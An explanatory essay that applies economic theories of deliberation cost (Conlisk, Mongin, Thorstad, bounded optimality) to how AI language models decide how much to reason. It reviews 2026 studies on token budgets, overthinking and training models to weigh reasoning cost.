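Mongin asks whether it is rational to optimize and concludes that it sometimes is not. A firm that uses optimization to decide whether to optimize keeps overturning its earlier answer. The weakness of the example is that the firm's output never changes. At the low wage, it makes 500 units at every level, and only the rule behind that number differs. An economist who wants to predict output can therefore ignore the regress. Mongin himself presents it as an argument rather than an impossibility theorem and says that it depends on his assumptions about costs. In his model, for instance,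 the same wage affects the cost of programming at every level.

Mongin argues that someone who optimizes up to a certain level and then accepts the result is not fully optimizing, so a defender of optimization cannot dismiss the higher levels by saying that people think only a few levels up. He counts this routine as bounded rationality, and the regress it leads to is harmless. Conlisk recommends something similar to modellers, though Mongin warns that such routines can be grossly inefficient. One example is the shopkeeper who does not know whether D² is 4 or 40,000.

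### Judging each level separately

People stop deliberating every day, and Lin asks in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* what could make stopping rational. In 1983, Jon Elster proposed satisficing, in which a person should at some level stop deliberating and settle for something good enough. Thorstad replies that nothing guarantees the result will be good enough. The person also has to decide what would count as good enough and in what order to look at the options, and thinking about that starts the regress again.

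Thorstad proposes to judge action, deliberation and higher-order deliberation separately. An action is rational if no other available action has a higher expected value, leaving aside the cost of finding it. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way does better once the cost of deliberating is counted, and the same test applies to thinking about how to deliberate. Each problem has its own answer, so the series does not need to converge. On many views, a person faces only the first few problems, because she cannot make real choices about the rest. If she could, the right answer would often be to do nothing, since, say, twelfth-order deliberation would cost too much and work too badly.

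These judgements can differ. Thorstad gives the example of a mother who is busy at work and preoccupied with feeding her children, educating them and keeping the lights on. She takes out a loan that she cannot repay, and her family loses its home. She may have divided her attention as well as anyone could, but taking the loan was still a mistake. Both judgements cannot be true if every result of rational deliberation is rational. Similarly, a shopkeeper who thinks for 4 units and charges 48 has set the wrong price despite doing the right amount of thinking.

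Thorstad also applies this to the bat-and-ball question. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible person accepts some wrong ones. That policy may be rational even though the wrong answers it allows are irrational. This defense is less convincing for the students in Nairobi with the large bonus, since a little checking was surely worth the effort at those stakes. They may have been irrational at more than one level, which Thorstad's approach allows.

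The best objection to Thorstad's standard for actions is that, under it, an action can be irrational even when the person could have found a better one only by a method of decision that was beyond them. Yet Thorstad accepts that rationality cannot require people to use such methods. The shopkeeper can write 50 on a price tag as easily as 48, but working out that 50 is the better price would take more thought than it is worth.

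Thorstad can answer that a standard for judging actions does not have to be a method for choosing them. That is fair, so 4 units can be the right amount of thought even if nobody calculates it. But it doesn't explain how the shopkeeper would arrive at 4. Thorstad points to research suggesting that people control their thinking largely through feelings that arise as they deliberate, without forming beliefs about their own reasoning. Such feelings would let her stop without solving F²(P), but they would not guarantee that she stopped after the right amount of thought.

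## Does deliberation cost help to explain and design AI agents?

Conlisk's survey is about people and firms. Its only link to machine learning is a short passage on classifier systems, programs that choose from a list of actions and come to favour those that have worked well, by rules loosely modelled on evolution. Computer scientists used them to show how a machine that starts with almost no knowledge could learn a task by trial and error. Economists later used them to study, for example, how a society settles on something to use as money. Conlisk reports a dispute over whether such simple learning makes the agents too primitive. In his terms, classifier systems are an adaptive closure of P, because they have no explicit deliberation cost.

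### Choosing the program instead of the thinking

AI researchers reached the trade-off between thought and decision quality by their own route. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which maximizes expected utility after allowing for deliberation costs. Simon, who also influenced Conlisk, wrote in 1976 about seeking the best decision "net of computational costs". Type II rationality resembles optimal imperfection and has the same difficulty. A chess program, for example, would have to choose which lines of play to examine, and finding the best set could take far more computation than examining those lines.

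In 1995 two computer scientists, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed optimizing the program instead of each episode of thinking. A program has bounded optimality if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, l is any program it can run, and E is the set of environments it may face. V is the average value of what happens when M runs l, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. Deliberation has a cost here only because the environment changes while the machine thinks. A chess program that thinks for too long loses on time, and V includes that loss. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian did not name it.

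They did find the best programs for a simpler case, a machine that reads zip codes and sorts letters. It has several reading procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. If every second costs a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is its quality and t its running time. Finding that program solves F(P) in advance. If the next letter could arrive at any moment, it can be better to run a quick procedure first and then a slower one, so that some answer is ready early. In a simulation with 40 neural networks to choose from, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network at the most productive speed, with no extra computing power.

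Bounded optimality ends the regress for the sorting machine, which runs its procedures in a fixed order and never has to decide how to think. But a designer has to find the program, and V leaves out the cost of finding it. She needs to know how fast and accurate each procedure is and how often letters arrive. For larger sets of programs, Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve. They suggest a looser standard, under which a program is acceptable if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. The designer still has to decide when to stop looking for a better program, so she now faces the regress herself.

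Deciding how much to deliberate is less of a problem for a designer, because she does it once and the program makes many decisions. When D² was either 100 or 400, choosing T sensibly saved the shopkeeper about 191 a year. The same calculation for a program that sets a million such prices would save about 191 million, enough to justify thinking hard about how much the program should deliberate. This advantage shrinks if the environment keeps changing. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that learns as it works may have no stable best program and may have to rewrite itself, and it would then face the designer's problem.

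### Charging for computation or limiting information

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, charge the agent for computation directly. The decision maker chooses an algorithm A with the highest expected utility, which in slightly simplified notation is

EU(A) = Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, A(s, t), K(A, s, t))

The input is t, the state of the world is s, and the algorithm's output is A(s, t). K is the algorithm's complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or even the difficulty of finding the algorithm. Because K is part of the utility function u, the decision maker can dislike computing even when she has no deadline. Suppose she is asked whether a number is prime. She wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. Without a computer, she would sensibly pass on most large numbers.

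The state s also includes her uncertainty about the algorithm, so she can be wrong about how long it will take or whether its answer is right. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that working out these probabilities takes computation too, which their formula does not count. They therefore stop at F(P), as Conlisk advises. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem for the agent, because a program can be the best available without containing an estimate of its own costs, but the designer still faces it.

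*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, which rejects metareasoning because of the regress, removes the agent's choice of effort altogether. The agent tries to find the best option until something interrupts it. To an outside observer, it then looks as though it had maximized

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]

where q(x) is the probability that it would choose option x before thinking and p(x) is the probability afterwards. The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far thinking has moved the agent from its initial tendencies, and α sets how much movement it can afford. For example, take two options worth 1 and 0 that are equally likely at the start. The agent picks the better one 73 percent of the time if α is 1, and 95 percent if α is 3. As in Conlisk's model, its behaviour runs from pure habit to the perfect choice.

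The weakness of this approach is that it measures how much a choice changes, not how much work the change took. Going from even odds to certainty about whether a number is prime counts as one bit of information for both a 5-digit number and a 500-digit one. A modeller would need a separate α for each problem to reflect the difference in work. The formula avoids the regress, but it takes as given the amount of thinking, which F(P) was supposed to explain.

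### Conlisk's terms applied to language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Conlisk wrote long before such models existed, so the following application of his ideas to them is an inference.

| Conlisk's term | The shopkeeper | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| X0 | Last year's price | The answer it gives without reasoning |
| T | Her effort | The computation it uses, often counted in tokens (fragments of words) |
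| C | The cost of a unit of effort | The price of each token in money or delay |
| X* | The best price | The correct answer, usually known only for test tasks |

Economists had to infer the cost of a household's thinking from its behaviour, but T and C can be measured for a language model. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers set how much their models reason. It also reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, solved 31.4 percent of a set of coding tasks at high effort, using about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5 percent at maximum effort, using about 75,000. Each additional solved task therefore took about 800,000 more tokens, five times the average per solved task at high effort. At an invented price of $3 per million tokens, that is about $2.40, so under optimal imperfection maximum effort is justified only if solving a task is worth more than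 that.

AI agents can also take most of their actions without reasoning first. In the computer-use tasks of *CLASHarness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 skipped reasoning before 95 percent of its actions at low effort and 76 percent at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol did so before about 10 percent of its actions at every effort setting.

A model that has learned in training when to stop reasoning follows a habit instead of solving F(P) each time. This is adaptive closure of F(P), so Conlisk's conditions for convergence suggest where the habit may fail. One condition is that the best amount of effort is the same for every problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the best reasoning budget ranged from 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest.

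*StartLux-Decision* (2026) applied one budget to every problem in training, penalizing a small model for reasoning beyond 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on problems where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095. Conlisk's condition is stricter than necessary, however, because a model can learn to recognize which problems need more thought, and then only the signs of difficulty have to stay the same.

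### Do models match their effort to the task?

*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) simulated 121 code edits under two policies. One policy read every file before making a change. The other estimated the size of the job, tried the smallest plausible edit and looked further only if a check failed. Both always succeeded, but the second cost 85 percent less. Neither policy involved a language model, and the first was designed to be wasteful, so the result shows how much effort an agent could waste but doesn't measure how much real agents waste.

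Their test of a real model gave much milder results. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, make five edits to a real software library, each three times under each set of instructions. Even when told to read everything first, it opened only one to four of the ten files on average. When told to estimate the job first, it used 18 percent fewer tokens than when told to be thorough, and 4 percent fewer than with a plain instruction, with no clear difference on the simplest edits. Many of the tokens also went to reading files, which Conlisk would count as gathering information.

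*TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten current models on interactive visual puzzles like those that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many thinking tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, and Claude Fable 5.1 used twice as many. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max used at most 7 percent more. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model but averaged 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved 32 percent of the tasks.

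*TuringSpace* concludes that stronger models succeed by allocating their thinking well. That is plausible, but better training could improve both ability and allocation without one causing the other. The amount of thinking also matters for some models. Raising the effort setting increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 29.6 to 74.4 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6 and 33.6 percent at every setting, so thinking equally little about every task might be its best policy.

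Models sometimes think less about harder problems. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 spent an average of 101,700 tokens on its failed attempts at the easiest problems and 73,900 at the hardest. The corresponding averages for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 31,300 and 19,900. The models may be giving up too early, but giving up is also optimal under F(P) when more thought is unlikely to help. Researchers would have to make the models continue and see whether they solve more problems to know which explanation is right.

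The evidence of overthinking is clearer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach a correct answer and then keep reasoning until they reach a wrong one, mostly because they make logical errors or misread images. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, experimenters controlled how long R1-32B, an older open model, reasoned. Its accuracy fell from about 54 percent at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 48 percent at 12,000 to 16,000. This contradicts Conlisk's condition that the expected error falls as T grows. For such a model, the best amount of thought is limited even if thinking is free.

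*The Coupling Tax* (2026) estimated how much Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could gain on grade-school mathematics by knowing in advance how hard each problem is. Giving each problem the model could solve the smallest sufficient token budget raised accuracy by 3 points over a fixed limit of 512 tokens, and used 22 percent fewer tokens. This is like letting the shopkeeper learn D² for free. A real model has to predict the difficulty, and will sometimes be wrong.

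### Training models to weigh the cost

Developers can put the cost of thinking into the training itself. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a method from 2024 by De Sabbata and colleagues, who gave a model the reward

R = [log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x)] − γ · l(z)

where x is the question, y the correct answer and z the model's reasoning. The part in square brackets measures how much the reasoning raised the probability, π, that the model would give the correct answer. The rest is the length of the reasoning, l(z), times a price per token, γ. This has the same form as F(P), with γ as C and l(z) as T. Models trained in this way reasoned briefly about easy problems and at greater length about hard ones.

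Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model to begin each response by choosing to answer immediately, reason briefly or reason at length. On MATH-500, its average response fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens and its accuracy from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. It also worked without retraining on easier problems, where it used 76 percent fewer tokens. The model makes its choice in a single token, so deciding how much to think takes almost no computation when it responds. The developers did the computation for that decision during training, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer would.

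When several problems share one time budget, thinking about one leaves less time for the others. Conlisk credits Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild (1975) with the first full model of deliberation cost, in which a decision maker has too little time to attend to every activity. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained language models for this situation, teaching them to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to skip those not worth attempting. In the most favourable comparison, on mathematics under a tight budget, the trained model scored 417 percent higher than the same model using the best alternative method.

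### Who pays for a mistake?

Kassenaar and colleagues' model makes about one more mistake in every 70 problems than the original model, and saves about 142,000 tokens for each extra mistake. The savings justify the extra mistakes on a mathematics test, but clearly not when a mistake means a wrong dose of medicine. A training reward that treats all errors alike does not reflect this difference.

Conlisk's shopkeeper bears the costs of both her thinking and her errors, so she has a reason to balance them. With an AI agent, these costs often fall on different people. A customer may act on a wrong answer, or the agent may harm someone who never agreed to use it. The company that runs the agent may gain from shorter reasoning if it charges a flat fee, or from longer reasoning if it charges by the token. F(P) subtracts one cost from one payoff without specifying who bears the cost or receives the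 payoff. Russell and Subramanian let the designer choose the utility function, so a program can be optimal under that function while causing losses the designer left out of it.

Under Conlisk's assumption of risk neutrality, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1, but a bank might reasonably want its agent to think much longer about the first.
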